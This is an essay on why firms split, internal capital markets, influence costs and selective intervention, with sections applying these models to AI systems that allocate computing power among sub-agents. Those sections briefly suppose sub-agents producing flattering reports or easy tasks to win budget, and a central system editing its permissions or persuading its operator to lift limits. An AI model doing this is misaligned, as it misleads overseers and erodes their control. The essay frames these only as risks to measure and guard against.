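*Spin-offs, divestitures, and conglomerate investment* (Çolak and Whited, 2007) is the main challenge to this evidence. Çolak and Whited found that companies that spin off or sell divisions differ in important ways from those that do not. After correcting for these differences and for errors in measuring q, they found no evidence that investment efficiency improved.

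The events that lead a company to split may improve its investment by themselves. For example, a new chief executive might allocate capital better and also want to shed a division. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's score for matching investment to opportunities rises from 40 to 60 after a split. If the scores of similar companies with similar new executives rose from 40 to 58 without a split, the split added 2 of the 20 points, and comparing only the scores before and after would wrongly attribute all 20 to it.

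Companies that split may be unusual in several ways. The units that Gertner and colleagues studied had operating profits averaging 5% of assets in the year they separated, while their parents earned nearly 14%. Businesses that are doing badly often recover whoever owns them, so a rise in these units' profits would be weak evidence that the split helped. Market conditions may matter too. *Corporate Divestitures* (2013) starts from the hypothesis that a company's tax rate, its share price relative to its true worth and investors' optimism influence its choice between a spin-off and a sale.

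Measurement error can produce an apparent improvement even when managers change nothing. An industry's q is only a rough guide to the opportunities of one division. It reflects the value of existing assets, while an investment decision depends on what the next project would earn. Errors of this kind make investment look less responsive than it is. In the simplest case,

measured sensitivity = true sensitivity × reliability,

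where reliability is the share of the variation in measured q that reflects real differences in opportunity. If the true sensitivity is always 0.03, but reliability rises from one third before the split to two thirds after it, the measured sensitivity doubles from 0.01 to 0.02.

The reliability of q could easily change at a split. Before a split, researchers often have to guess how a division's assets were spread across industries. A paper mill whose parent also owns a lumber business may also have different opportunities from an independent paper mill, so the industry's q may describe the mill better once it leaves its parent. For this change in reliability alone to explain the main result of Gertner and colleagues, a rise from 0.008 to 0.026, q would have to be less than a third as reliable before the split as after it.

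They checked for such a change in two ways. Among the 57 unrelated units that operated in a single industry, where matching a unit to its industry took little guesswork, the improvement was about the same. They also reasoned that if poor matching caused the result, the units' profits should follow industry profits more closely after the split, but they did not. These checks make it unlikely that poor matching explains the whole improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the checks do not address selection. Companies may choose a spin-off because their investment is especially badly allocated, and if so, even a real improvement would be larger than a typical conglomerate could expect.

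Çolak and Whited studied the investment efficiency of conglomerates, so their result bears most directly on claims about the company as a whole and the businesses it keeps. Feldman used later spin-offs as well, but her study does not fully answer them. She matched companies on size and profit, which leaves out most of the reasons a company might split, and she still relied on industry q. Still, failing to find an improvement does not show that there was none, because corrections of this kind usually make estimates less precise, and a modest effect could go undetected.

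If an operator splits an AI system after a run of poor results and the results then improve, the split may not be the cause. The results might have recovered anyway, and the separate systems may keep clearer records that make their decisions look better.

### Which gains depend on independence?

The rise in share prices at the announcement is the best supported of these gains, and it is probably larger for unrelated businesses. It is also well documented that unrelated units invest more in line with their industry's prospects after they leave, and Feldman found the same pattern in a different sample of spin-offs. It is not yet known whether separation causes that change. The evidence for improvement in the remaining parent is weaker, because the improvement fades within three years and may be partly due to the disruption before the split.

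Even when a split causes a gain, delegation might have achieved the same gain. Arte and Vähämaa report nearly the same average correlation for outright sales (0.195) and partial flotations (0.202) as for spin-offs (0.189). Yet a sale usually puts the business under a new headquarters, and a partial flotation leaves the old one in control. If investors mainly valued independence, we would expect a higher correlation for spin-offs. The comparison is rough, because sales and flotations also raise cash and a partial flotation is sometimes the first step towards a full separation.

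Gertner and colleagues could not tell why investment improved, and their possible explanations require different degrees of independence. Headquarters may have been using one unit's money to support another. It could stop doing this without a split, so if this was the problem, a split is worthwhile only when headquarters cannot correct its own decisions. Managers may have stronger incentives in an independent company, although a parent can copy some of these by tying pay to a division's results. Or managers may learn from a share price that reflects only their business, which requires the unit to have its own shares.

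## Why do headquarters misallocate resources among divisions?

If a headquarters keeps underfunding its best division, either something prevents it from stopping or the people in charge gain from the mistake. Economists call the process by which a headquarters divides money among its divisions an internal capital market, and they have built several models of what goes wrong in it. They developed these models partly in reply to an earlier argument that a headquarters should be good at allocating money.

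### The case for headquarters

A headquarters that owns a toy maker and a brewer can move money from the toy maker to the brewer halfway through the year if the brewer has a better idea, whereas a bank that has lent to the toy maker cannot take its money back for that reason. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, called moving money to the divisions with the best prospects "winner-picking". Headquarters can create value this way even if the company as a whole cannot raise any more money than before.

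A chief executive might prefer to fund her favourite divisions. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, set out the usual reply before criticising it. An executive who enjoys running a big company may make it too big, but at any given size she would rather it were worth more, so she has reason to put the money where it earns most. This argument assumes that what she gets out of the job rises and falls with the value of the whole company.

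Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 units of money to invest. Division A can use up to 80 units and makes a net gain of 0.5 on each. Division B can use any amount and gains 0.1 per unit. A headquarters that picks winners gives 80 to A and 20 to B, for a total gain of 40 + 2 = 42. If the divisions were separate companies that started with 30 and 70 and could not trade funds, they would gain only 15 + 7 = 22. The headquarters adds 20 by moving 50 units from B to A, where each unit gains 0.4 more.

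Financial markets can partly replace headquarters in moving money between businesses. If the separate companies pay 0.1 per unit moved, to cover fees and the lender's checks, they will move 50 from B to A, for a net gain of 42 − 5 = 37.

The headquarters in this example knows that A is the better division, but if it had forty divisions, it might not know which were best. In Stein's model, internal capital markets may work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects. Winner-picking can also weaken incentives. Gautier and Heider point out that a manager with excellent prospects expects headquarters to fund him even if his division earns little this year, so he has less reason to earn the money himself.

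### Time spent on lobbying

A headquarters learns much of what it knows about a division from the division's managers, who care what it concludes. Influence costs are the losses from people spending time trying to sway a decision instead of doing useful work. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, argued that the prospect of decline and layoffs increases these costs in a company with several units, because managers of a failing division put their effort into persuading headquarters not to shrink it. A focused firm has less of this problem, presumably because its managers have no other division to take money from.

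Lobbying in this model doesn't sway headquarters, which still invests the right amount in each division. The only loss is the time managers spend lobbying. That loss alone helps explain why companies tend to sell units that are doing badly, and why the buyers are often already in a related business.

It may seem odd that anyone would lobby a headquarters that sees through it. Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, gives a formal explanation. The person making the decision expects managers to slant the evidence and corrects for it. A manager who reported honestly would suffer the same correction and look worse than he is, so everyone slants. In Powell's model, the effort a manager puts into this is

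effort = N × a × d × w,

where N is the number of decisions that affect him but that someone else makes, a is how much he cares about them, d is how far his preferred decision lies from the other person's, and w is the weight that the other person gives to evidence he can slant. If any of the four is zero, the lobbying stops.

The value of the work lost to this effort is half the square of the effort, because a manager first gives up his least useful work and then work that matters more. Suppose two managers care about two decisions, and a × d × w is 1 for each of them. If each controls one decision, each puts in an effort of 1, and the total loss is ½ + ½ = 1. If one manager controls both decisions, the other puts in an effort of 2, and the loss doubles to 2.

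This favours dividing control, but a company can also keep control at the centre and make lobbying harder, for example by limiting managers' access to the boss or promoting by seniority instead of judgement. Such rules lead to some bad decisions, but Powell's model suggests that they may still be worth having in an integrated firm. Lobbying also happens between separate companies, as when a customer presses its supplier for better delivery slots or the best batch of goods. To justify a split, separate companies must therefore do better than a headquarters that already has sensible rules against lobbying.

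### Paying managers with capital

Wasted time does not explain why headquarters would give money to the wrong division. If headquarters has to buy off a difficult manager, a bonus is cheaper for the company than a factory nobody needs. Scharfstein and Stein argue that the chief executive also works for someone else, and that she personally gives up less by approving the factory than by paying the bonus.

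Their model has two periods. In the first, each division manager splits his time between running his division and improving his prospects elsewhere, for instance by accepting needless speaking engagements. By the second period he knows the business well enough to be hard to replace. The chief executive can keep him only if

salary + γ × (his division's output) ≥ the value of his outside offer,

where γ is the small share of output that he enjoys as perks or prestige.

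Managers of weak divisions do more of this résumé-polishing for two reasons. Their divisions lose little output when they spend an hour on it. And managers of strong divisions will get large budgets anyway, so they are content to stay and have nothing to gain from an outside offer.

The chief executive can satisfy a restless manager with a higher salary or a bigger budget. She may prefer the bigger budget because she gets only a small share φ of the company's output but benefits from every dollar she saves on salaries. In the basic model, she can spend those savings on herself. She may make the same choice if her pay depends on profits, or if she plans to sell shares soon and wants to report good earnings.

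Suppose that γ and φ are both 0.05, and that the next unit of capital would produce 1.5 in the strong division but 1.1 in the weak one. If she moves that unit to the weak division, output falls by 0.4, and her share of the loss is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The weak division's manager gains 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.055, so she can pay him that much less. Her net gain is 0.035, and the investors bear nearly all of the lost output.

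She may keep moving capital to the weak division until the strong division's next unit of capital produces 1 + γ/φ times as much as the weak division's, which is twice as much with these numbers. If she bore the whole loss, φ would be 1 and she would stop at 1.05 times. The misallocation therefore depends on the chief executive bearing little of the loss and on investors being unable to set each division's budget themselves.

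Economists call this pattern corporate socialism because strong divisions subsidise weak ones. It is worst when a very weak division shares a company with a very strong one. The problem doesn't arise when both divisions are strong, since neither manager wants to leave. When both are weak, both managers need placating, but taking capital from one to please the other would leave the first less satisfied, so the chief executive pays both in cash and invests correctly. With two middling divisions, the outcome depends on what the managers expect of each other. Both may work honestly, or each may polish his résumé because he expects the other to win a bigger budget by doing so.

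Separating the weak division from the strong one lets the strong division keep its capital. The weak division's manager still polishes his résumé, but his new chief executive has to pay him in cash. A split can also free two middling divisions from defensive lobbying, but it does not help two weak ones. So differences between divisions are a better reason to split than the weakness of any one of them. Scharfstein and Stein caution, however, that their model leaves out the benefits of a common headquarters, and that winner-picking may also be most valuable when the divisions differ most.

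A separate study of conglomerates by Scharfstein supports their emphasis on the chief executive's incentives. He found that divisions' investment followed their industries' prospects more closely where top managers owned more of the company's shares. If that relationship is causal, a company could reduce misallocation by giving its executives a larger stake, without giving up any divisions. However, unrecorded differences between divisions and independent firms may have biased his results.

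### Paying for cooperation

*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) argues that a headquarters that works faithfully for the owners may still favour a weak division if it needs that division's cooperation. *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the working paper, illustrates this with Gucci, whose handbags and perfumes share a brand. Each division can invest in ways that protect the brand, or it can let quality slip and raise its own profits at the other's expense. The company does best if both protect the brand.

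Headquarters has limited power over the division managers, so it cannot simply order them to protect the brand. Managers are more tempted to act selfishly as the divisions become more unequal in resources or opportunities. In the model, headquarters can restore cooperation only by moving money from the more promising division to the one with worse opportunities. It knowingly accepts a lower return on that money to avoid a larger loss.

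The model predicts that money flows towards good opportunities when divisions are similar, but can flow to the least efficient division when they are not. Rajan and his co-authors found both patterns among diversified American firms between 1980 and 1993, and also found that firms with more diverse divisions were worth less. Scharfstein and Stein's account fits better on why executives' shareholdings should matter, which this model doesn't explain because its headquarters already acts for the owners.

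The two models also have different implications for a split. Suppose the brand is worth 10 more when both divisions look after it, and the transfer that secures their cooperation costs 4. Splitting the company saves the 4, but the handbag maker and the perfume maker still share a brand, and they no longer have a common headquarters that can pay them to protect it. Unless they can write a contract that gets both to protect the brand, the split leaves the owners worse off by 6.

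### When separation beats an even-handed headquarters

In the earlier example, a winner-picking headquarters gained 42 from its budget of 100. If it has to keep both managers happy and gives each division 50, it gains 25 + 5 = 30. That is less than the 37 gained by the separate companies, which started with 30 and 70 and moved 50 between them at a cost of 0.1 per unit.

If moving money costs c per unit, the separate companies gain 42 − 50c. This is more than the even-handed headquarters' 30 only if c is below 0.24. Between 0.24 and 0.4, the companies would still trade with each other but gain less than 30. Above 0.4, moving a unit from B to A costs more than it gains, so nothing moves and the companies are back at 22.

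The threshold depends on how much money A starts with. If A had started with only 10, the companies would have to move 70, and separation would do better than the even split only if c were below about 0.17. If A had started with 50, separation could never do worse than the even split, because the companies would start from it. A one-off cost of separation also lowers the threshold, and a cost of 2 would reduce it from 0.24 to 0.20.

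Headquarters can also do better than an even split without allocating perfectly. If it gives A an amount x, up to 80, it gains 10 + 0.4x. At a trading cost of 0.1, this beats separation as long as A gets more than 67.5 of the 100, so a headquarters that somewhat underfunds its best division may still be worth keeping.

### How large is the distortion?

Matvos and Seru (2011), in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, estimated both sides of this trade-off from American data for 1980 to 2006. They modelled a headquarters that invests, raises money and holds cash, then searched for the parameter values that best explained what companies with two or three divisions actually did. The headquarters in their model judges each division by

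perceived productivity = (1 − λ) × its own productivity + λ × the average of the company's divisions.

Headquarters judges divisions on their merits if λ is 0 and treats them all alike if λ is 1. The estimate of λ was 0.76 with Tobin's q as the measure of productivity and 0.69 with accounting returns.

In the average two-division company, the stronger division was 1.32 times as productive as the weaker. With λ at 0.76, headquarters acts as though the weaker division were 12% more productive than it is and the stronger one 9% less, which shrinks the stronger division's lead from 32% to about 7%. The distortion is larger where the divisions are more unequal, as predicted by both Scharfstein and Stein, and Rajan and colleagues.

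Misallocation has to be weighed against the cost of raising money outside the company. Matvos and Seru tracked conditions in financial markets with the TED spread, which is the interest rate on loans between banks minus the rate on short-term American government debt. Raising $14 million, the median amount in their sample, cost a company about $7 million when the spread was below 1%, over $12 million when it was 1.5%, and more than $25 million when it was 2%. They inferred these costs from companies' behaviour, so the figures include anything that made companies reluctant to raise money, not just fees.

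Money that is already inside the company is therefore worth most when financial markets are in trouble. Matvos and Seru exposed their simulated companies to the financial conditions of the 2008 crisis and held everything else constant. In the first year, the conglomerate discount narrowed by about a sixth, from about 21% to 17.5%. It narrowed by 30% for companies with the most unequal divisions. The discount in the real data narrowed by more, about 5 percentage points, and Matvos and Seru attribute 3.5 of those to the cost of outside finance. The average simulated conglomerate was still worth less than comparable independent firms, even at the height of the crisis.

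Poor measures of opportunity could distort the estimate, as in the studies of spin-offs, and make a sensible headquarters look socialist. *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets*, a survey of the research by Maksimovic and Phillips (2006), reports Villalonga's finding that the standard database put over 80% of reported segments under an industry code that did not match their largest industry. Matvos and Seru tried to avoid this problem by using changes in the price of oil, which alter the gap between two divisions' opportunities for reasons outside the company's control. A measurement error would have to move with the oil price in a very particular way to produce their result.

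Maksimovic and Phillips report that the selection effect that may account for the discount could also explain the pattern of investment without any misallocation. A structural estimate like Matvos and Seru's depends on the model being roughly right, and any other reason for investment to respond weakly to opportunities may also affect the estimate of λ. The estimate also doesn't identify the cause of socialism, and Matvos and Seru leave open whether it comes from bargaining with division managers, from the executives' relations with investors, or from both.

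### Selling a good division to raise cash

A company may also part with a division that headquarters has treated well. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2023) models a firm with two divisions that finds outside finance expensive and can run out of cash. When the firm has plenty of cash, it gives more to the more productive division. When cash is short, it gives more to the division whose results vary least, even if the other is more productive, because one bad result could force the firm to raise money on poor terms.

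If the firm runs out of cash, it may sell one division to fund the other, and sometimes it sells a productive one. Dai and colleagues call this a spin-off, but it counts as a sale here because the firm receives cash for the division. A division usually cannot be sold in small pieces, so the sale may raise more than the firm needs, and the firm pays the rest to its shareholders.

A firm with corporate socialism loses less from such a sale, because it gives up the benefits of having two divisions but also ends the politics between them. A well-run conglomerate has more to lose. Diversification helps it while cash is plentiful, since the divisions' good and bad years partly offset each other, but becomes a handicap when it needs to sell. This is a theory, with no estimate of how often companies sell for such reasons, but it implies that the sale of a productive division is poor evidence that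 headquarters was harming the division.

### Computing power in place of money

The allocation example also applies to an AI system. Let the budget be 100 units of computing power, let A be a drug-discovery part and B a shipping part, and let the gains be the value of their work. A centre that ranks the parts correctly gains 42. If the parts become separate systems, c is the cost of moving a unit of computing power between them, including bargaining and any data transfer. The split loses none of the benefit of central allocation if each part can rent all the computing power it can use at the price the centre pays. Winner-picking matters when computing power is scarce or expensive to get from outside.

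Influence costs arise if a part wants more computing power than the centre would choose to give it, and the centre relies on evidence that the part can slant. A sub-agent might then use some of its budget on flattering reports, or on easy tasks that make its results look good. The parts of an AI system may or may not have such aims. If they do, the centre can still give their reports little weight if it tests both parts on the same tasks and chooses those tasks itself. This lowers w in Powell's formula, which reduces lobbying.

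For Scharfstein and Stein's model to apply, the centre must also need a particular part and be unable to replace it easily. Usually it could start another copy of the same model with the same instructions, so the part would have no bargaining power. An exception would be a sub-agent that had built up months of notes that no other copy could use. Scharfstein and Stein consider a similar case, in which a manager keeps his accounts so opaque that any successor would struggle. The centre must also gain from using computing power as the reward. If its operator scores it by how many projects are still running, for example, it may give a weak project more computing power to keep it alive. If it is scored on the total value of the work, its score falls by the full value lost to any misallocation, and the model predicts very little distortion.

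The loss in the model of Rajan and colleagues occurs only when the parts together produce something that each is tempted to neglect, such as a shared database, and the centre cannot make them maintain it. Under delegation, the centre can overrule or replace a part that neglects the database, so this loss should appear only if the centre cannot detect the neglect in time. Fragmentation would make the problem harder, because two systems would still depend on the database and neither could order the other to maintain it.

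An operator could measure λ for an AI system much more directly than Matvos and Seru could for companies. The operator would give the centre several parts of known productivity and record how much computing power each one received. A high λ could mean that the parts were lobbying, but it could also mean that the centre divided budgets evenly out of habit. In that case, new instructions or a fixed allocation rule could correct the problem without a split.

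The model of Dai and colleagues applies to an AI system if running out of computing power does lasting damage and the system cannot cheaply get more. Such a system might hand a productive part to another operator in exchange for enough computing power to keep the rest running. Well before doing so, it would have good reason to favour tasks with predictable computing needs over tasks with a higher expected return. Anyone who measured only the productivity of its parts could easily mistake this caution for corporate socialism.

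## Why can one large firm not do everything that many small firms do?

The models of internal capital markets explain how a headquarters can do harm, but a headquarters that does harm could in principle stop. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, turned this thought into a puzzle about why small firms exist at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A large firm can own everything that a set of small firms owns and employ the same people.
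2. Its headquarters can leave each unit to work exactly as it would on its own.
3. Headquarters can step in only when doing so brings a net gain, a policy that Williamson calls selective intervention.
4. The large firm then never does worse than the small firms together, and sometimes does better.
5. Its owners therefore have nothing to gain by splitting it.

Suppose the units would produce v in some period without intervention, and intervention would change this by g. Headquarters steps in only if g is positive, so the large firm produces v + max(g, 0), which is never less than v. Delegation (D) would then always be at least as good as fragmentation (F) in the test for a split, even before subtracting the cost of separation (S).

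Small firms exist and large ones split, so the argument must be wrong somewhere. The usual explanation, that nobody can manage a business of unlimited size, is not enough, because a merger makes neither firm harder to run if headquarters leaves each decision with the person who already makes it. Williamson once argued that reports and orders become garbled as they pass through more layers of management, but he later pointed out that this limits a firm only if headquarters insists on managing everything.

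### How a unit changes when it joins a larger firm

Williamson argues that headquarters cannot leave an acquired unit exactly as it was, even if it intends to. He imagines a manufacturer that buys a supplier from the man who owns and runs it, and keeps him on as manager. The manufacturer tries to preserve his incentives by letting him keep whatever profit the division makes, with an agreed formula for the price of its parts. In return, the manager must follow the manufacturer's orders when circumstances change, or lose his job.

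The manager still keeps the profit, but the manufacturer now owns the machines. Suppose skipping maintenance saves 10 but lowers the machines' value by 25. He would have lost 15 by skipping it when he was the owner, but as a manager he gains 10 and the manufacturer loses 25. The manufacturer can send inspectors, but nobody had to pay for them when the supplier was independent.

The manufacturer can also take advantage of the manager. No formula for the price of the parts covers every future change, so the manufacturer has to revise the price from time to time. It also decides how much overhead to charge to the division. If the division earns 20, and the manufacturer cuts its revenue by 5 and charges it another 10 for overhead, the manager's profit falls to 5 although nothing in the factory has changed. An independent supplier could refuse such terms and put his machines to other uses, but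 a manager who left would have to leave the machines behind.

Rewards for innovation are also weaker inside a large firm. If the division develops a cheaper process at the manufacturer's suggestion, the buying division can ask for some of the credit, and headquarters, which can share out the gain, will find it hard to refuse. When a project fails, the division that ran it can ask headquarters for relief. It therefore gains less from success and loses less from failure than an independent firm would. Even an honest headquarters has this problem, because the division's managers cannot easily check that it has kept its word.

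Williamson cites a case from Branko Horvat in which a computer centre in a socialist enterprise could not cover its costs. The enterprise's council, expecting little improvement, promised the centre's staff a share of any that occurred. A new manager then achieved a very large improvement. The council cancelled the scheme, arguing that the staff could not be allowed to earn more than everyone else, and the centre went back to losing money.

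A firm can avoid many of these troubles by paying the manager a salary instead of a share of the profit. He then has less reason to wear out the machines or worry about the accounts, and he accepts changes of plan more readily. But he also has less reason to cut costs or look for a better process. Although the large firm adapts more easily than the small ones, it does not match them in everything because its managers make less effort.

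In most large companies, the managers of a division already worked for a salary before any merger, so they had no owner's incentive to lose. Williamson recognises that lost incentives therefore can't explain the limits of these firms, and he relies instead on what he calls the costs of bureaucracy. Executives overestimate their ability to manage complicated matters, and some interfere for reasons of their own. Promotion goes to people who get on with colleagues in other divisions. A firm holds an inquiry into a failing division and gives it a second chance, whereas a customer would drop a failing supplier at once. The argument about conglomerates run by salaried managers depends mostly on these costs, which are plausible, but Williamson notes that there is little research on them.

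Williamson's best-documented corporate case is Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, which bought the oil explorer Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980. Tenneco agreed to run Houston as an independent subsidiary and offered its experts special pay, but felt obliged to pay all its employees by the same standard. By October 1981 Houston had lost 34% of its managers and 25% of its exploration staff, largely because independent producers offered them a share in the oil they found. Tenneco could no longer keep Houston as a separate unit. People leave after many acquisitions, though, and Williamson calls his examples only suggestive.

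### The cost of joining and the cost of interfering

Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, objects that most of this concerns the cost of integration rather than the cost of intervention. The manager who neglects his machines does so because he no longer owns them, and he would neglect them just as much if headquarters never gave him an order. Foss accepts that some of the promises on Williamson's list do concern intervention: to reset internal prices fairly, to reward innovation in full and to leave promotion prospects as they were. Headquarters can break these promises by stepping in, and the harm comes from the broken commitment.

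The objection matters because the two problems have different remedies. If neglect of the machines is the problem, a firm can change how it pays the manager or inspect the machines more often. If broken promises are the problem, somebody has to limit what headquarters can do. Foss also doubts that promises between firms are kept much better than promises within one. When an independent supplier has built a special factory for one customer, the customer can demand better terms once the money is spent, a problem known as hold-up. Where courts are weak, a promise inside a firm may be more reliable than a contract between firms.

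Headquarters may also keep a promise that nobody can enforce, because breaking it would be expensive later. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. She can still delegate informally if her long-term interest leads her to keep her word. In a simple version of this reasoning, she keeps it when

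one-off gain from breaking the promise < yearly loss from distrust / interest rate.

If a firm's boss would gain 10 by cancelling a bonus but then lose 3 every year from reduced effort, she pays the bonus, because at an interest rate of 10% the yearly losses are worth 30 today. If she expects to sell the division in a year, she would lose only about 3 and will probably cancel the bonus.

Some companies have tried to commit themselves more firmly to not interfering. *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* (Klein, 2010) discusses Google's "autonomous units", which could run like start-ups with almost no approvals from headquarters, while Google supplied legal services, office space and travel. Insiders doubted that the arrangement would work, and Google remained free to end it. In 1984, General Motors bought only 11% of a small company called Teknowledge. According to Williamson, it feared that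 buying the whole company would destroy what made it valuable. A minority shareholder has little power to interfere, so it doesn't have to promise not to.

Customers may doubt, as managers do, that a large parent can leave a small brand alone. Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, infers that drinkers have this doubt from how carefully Molson Coors, a very large brewer, hid that it made the craft beer Blue Moon. However, drinkers may simply like buying from small companies.

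### When intervention does more harm than good

Intervention can also fail because the centre makes mistakes, even if everyone keeps every promise. Suppose that autonomous parts produce 100 per period. In 20% of periods the centre notices something that the parts have missed, and stepping in adds 15. If it intervenes only then, the average is

100 + 0.2 × 15 = 103.

This is the large firm of the original argument, which does everything the small ones do and more. But suppose the centre also steps in by mistake in a further 30% of periods, and each mistake costs 12. The average becomes

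100 + 0.2 × 15 − 0.3 × 12 = 99.4.

The parts would now do slightly better alone. If the centre makes mistakes in 25% of periods, it breaks even, so it can be wrong more often than right and still be worth having.

However, a centre that kept good records would notice that its interventions lose more than they gain. It intervenes in half of all periods, and 60% of its interventions are mistakes, so the average intervention loses 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 15 = 1.2. It could then stop intervening and get back to 100 without a split, unless it was overconfident, as Williamson suspects managers generally are, or benefited from being in charge.

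Even then, a split raises the average by only 0.6, from 99.4 to 100. If separation costs more than that per period, the owners are better off keeping the meddling centre. They might do better still with a rule that lets the centre intervene only on strong evidence. If the rule allows half of the useful interventions and a sixth of the mistaken ones, the average is 100 + 0.1 × 15 − 0.05 × 12 = 100.9, which is better than never intervening.

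These figures assume that the parts work equally well whether or not they expect interference. If they put in less effort because they expect the centre to overrule them, the 100 falls, and a fall of more than 3 would outweigh the benefit of even perfectly selective intervention. Economists have mostly expected the prospect of intervention to reduce effort, but *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) shows that it can increase effort instead. Its example is Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Apple's designers often said that his interventions motivated them, because he kept the best features of their work and threw out the worst.

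In their model, an employee looks for ideas, and a manager may then learn how good each one is. Suppose 70% of ideas would bring the employee 10 and the rest would cost him 10, so the average idea is worth 4 to him. The manager learns how good half of the ideas are. If she rejects exactly the ones that would hurt him, the average rises to 5.5 and he has more reason to look for ideas. If she instead rejects the same number of ideas that would benefit him, the average falls to 2.5. So interference discourages people when their interests conflict with the manager's, and can encourage them when their interests are close and the manager knows something useful.

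Foss's later paper *More on Selective Intervention* reports a study he carried out with three colleagues at a large European financial services firm. It covered 528 units in 13 countries, grouped into 48 functions such as IT and human resources. Units carried out their function's strategy better where staff saw headquarters intervening often. Foss suggests that staff learn what headquarters wants from frequent interventions but have to guess when interventions are rare. The study measured how well units carried out a strategy set from above, and a unit may carry out a poor strategy well. The result is still evidence against the assumption that a headquarters does best by rarely intervening.

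### Why it matters who owns the assets

A related theory explains the limits of firms without assuming that headquarters is foolish or overconfident. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that a contract cannot list every use of an asset. The owner has the residual rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. When a manufacturer buys its supplier, it takes over these rights from the supplier's manager. The manufacturer then has more reason to invest in the relationship, and the manager has less. The merger is worthwhile only if the manufacturer's investment matters more than the manager's.

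Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as the power to keep others from using an asset. They illustrate it with a chef, a skipper and a rich customer on a yacht. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that will be worth 240 to this customer and nothing elsewhere. The three cannot write a contract in advance, so they bargain after the chef has learned it.

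If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the customer. Each of the three gets a third of the 240, so the chef would receive 80 for a skill that would cost him 100 to learn. He does not learn it, and a gain of 140 is lost. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef and the customer can replace the skipper and split the 240 equally. The chef would then get 120, so he learns the cuisine. He would also learn it if he owned the yacht.

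Ownership in this example protects an investment made before the bargain, but the investor should not always own the asset. If the skipper could also add 240 by spending 100 on learning the history of the local islands, the customer should own the yacht, because then both the chef and the skipper would invest. Hart and Moore also show that assets that are useless without each other should have the same owner. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, a customer who had invested would have to bargain with two owners instead of one.

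The theory fits a spin-off less well than it fits the yacht. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (Holmström, 1999) argues that the Hart–Moore model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The manager of a spun-off toy maker does not own the toy factory, and a new board can shut him out of it just as the old headquarters could. He may still bargain more successfully with a board that cares only about toys.

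### Can an AI system stop itself from interfering?

An AI system could clearly meet the first condition of Williamson's argument, since one system can run the same models on the same computers as several separate systems. The doubtful conditions are that the centre can leave the parts alone and that it will step in only when doing so helps.

A headquarters finds it hard to bind itself partly because courts seldom review a firm's internal decisions. An AI system may have an operator who can enforce such commitments as a court would. For example, the operator could set the system's permissions so that the centre cannot change the shipping part's computing budget for a month unless losses pass a fixed limit. This restriction binds the centre only if the centre can neither edit the permissions nor talk the operator into changing them.

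Williamson compares this kind of restraint to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Odysseus could be untied once the ship had passed them. Similarly, a temporary lock on the centre's powers gives the parts some of the benefit of independence, and the operator can still reunite them later. If the lock is permanent and covers all of the centre's powers, and the parts also hold their own resources, the operator has in effect split the system.

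The centre could also limit itself by staying ignorant. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that Orzach and Quist build on, a manager who learns little about a proposal usually approves it, so her employee can act almost as if he had the final say. An operator could do the same in an AI system by denying the centre access to a part's working notes. But this would prevent many useful interventions as well as mistaken ones.

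It is less clear that the parts of an AI system would react to a broken promise. Williamson's manager reacts because he wants money and a career and can remember how headquarters treated him. A sub-agent that started this morning, with no record of earlier promises, cannot react to their being broken. It may still let a shared database decay if its score depends only on this month's deliveries, much as the manager lets his machines wear out, but better scoring would fix that.

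A part that aims only to help the whole system may also do less work if the centre often overrules it. Suppose that a careful plan uses computing power worth 5 and adds 8 if the centre uses it. If the centre overrules half of the plans, the expected gain is only 4, so the part should not plan. This sensibly saves computing power if the centre is right to overrule the plans, but if it is wrong, the system loses the benefit of planning on top of the damage from the mistakes. An operator could look for this effect by giving the same tasks to two groups of sub-agents, showing only one group a history of overruled work, and comparing the results.

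The property-rights account depends even more on private interests. A chef who cared about the total would compare the 240 with the 100 and learn the cuisine whoever owned the yacht. Similarly, if the parts of an AI system have no interests of their own, the centre can fund a part's training from the common budget without bargaining over the proceeds. Ownership would matter again if the parts belonged to different operators, who would have interests to protect.

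### Parts that share one aim

Team theory is the study of groups whose members want the same thing but know different things. Marschak and Radner (1972), in *Economic Theory of Teams*, ask how such a group should gather information and divide it among its decision-makers. Each member i observes some information xᵢ and follows a rule aᵢ that turns this information into an action. The team chooses the rules to maximise

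E[u(a₁(x₁), …, aₙ(xₙ), x)],

where x is the true state of the world and E means the average over everything that might happen. There is a single payoff u for the whole team, so no member can gain at another's expense.

Even a team like this has good reason to delegate. Suppose the shipping part of an AI system has two possible routes each day, one worth 10 units of value and the other 4, and only the shipping part can see the state of the roads. A centre that chose without a report would pick the better route half the time and get 7 on average. If it asked for a report each day, and each report used up 1 unit of value, it would get 9. If it let the shipping part choose, it would get 10.

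Now suppose that on one day in ten the centre learns that the destination has changed, which makes the other route better. If the centre doesn't step in, the shipping part chooses the wrong route on that day, and the average falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If the centre can send an order that lowers that day's result by 1, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9. Stepping in only on such days is called selective intervention, and here it raises the average by 0.5.

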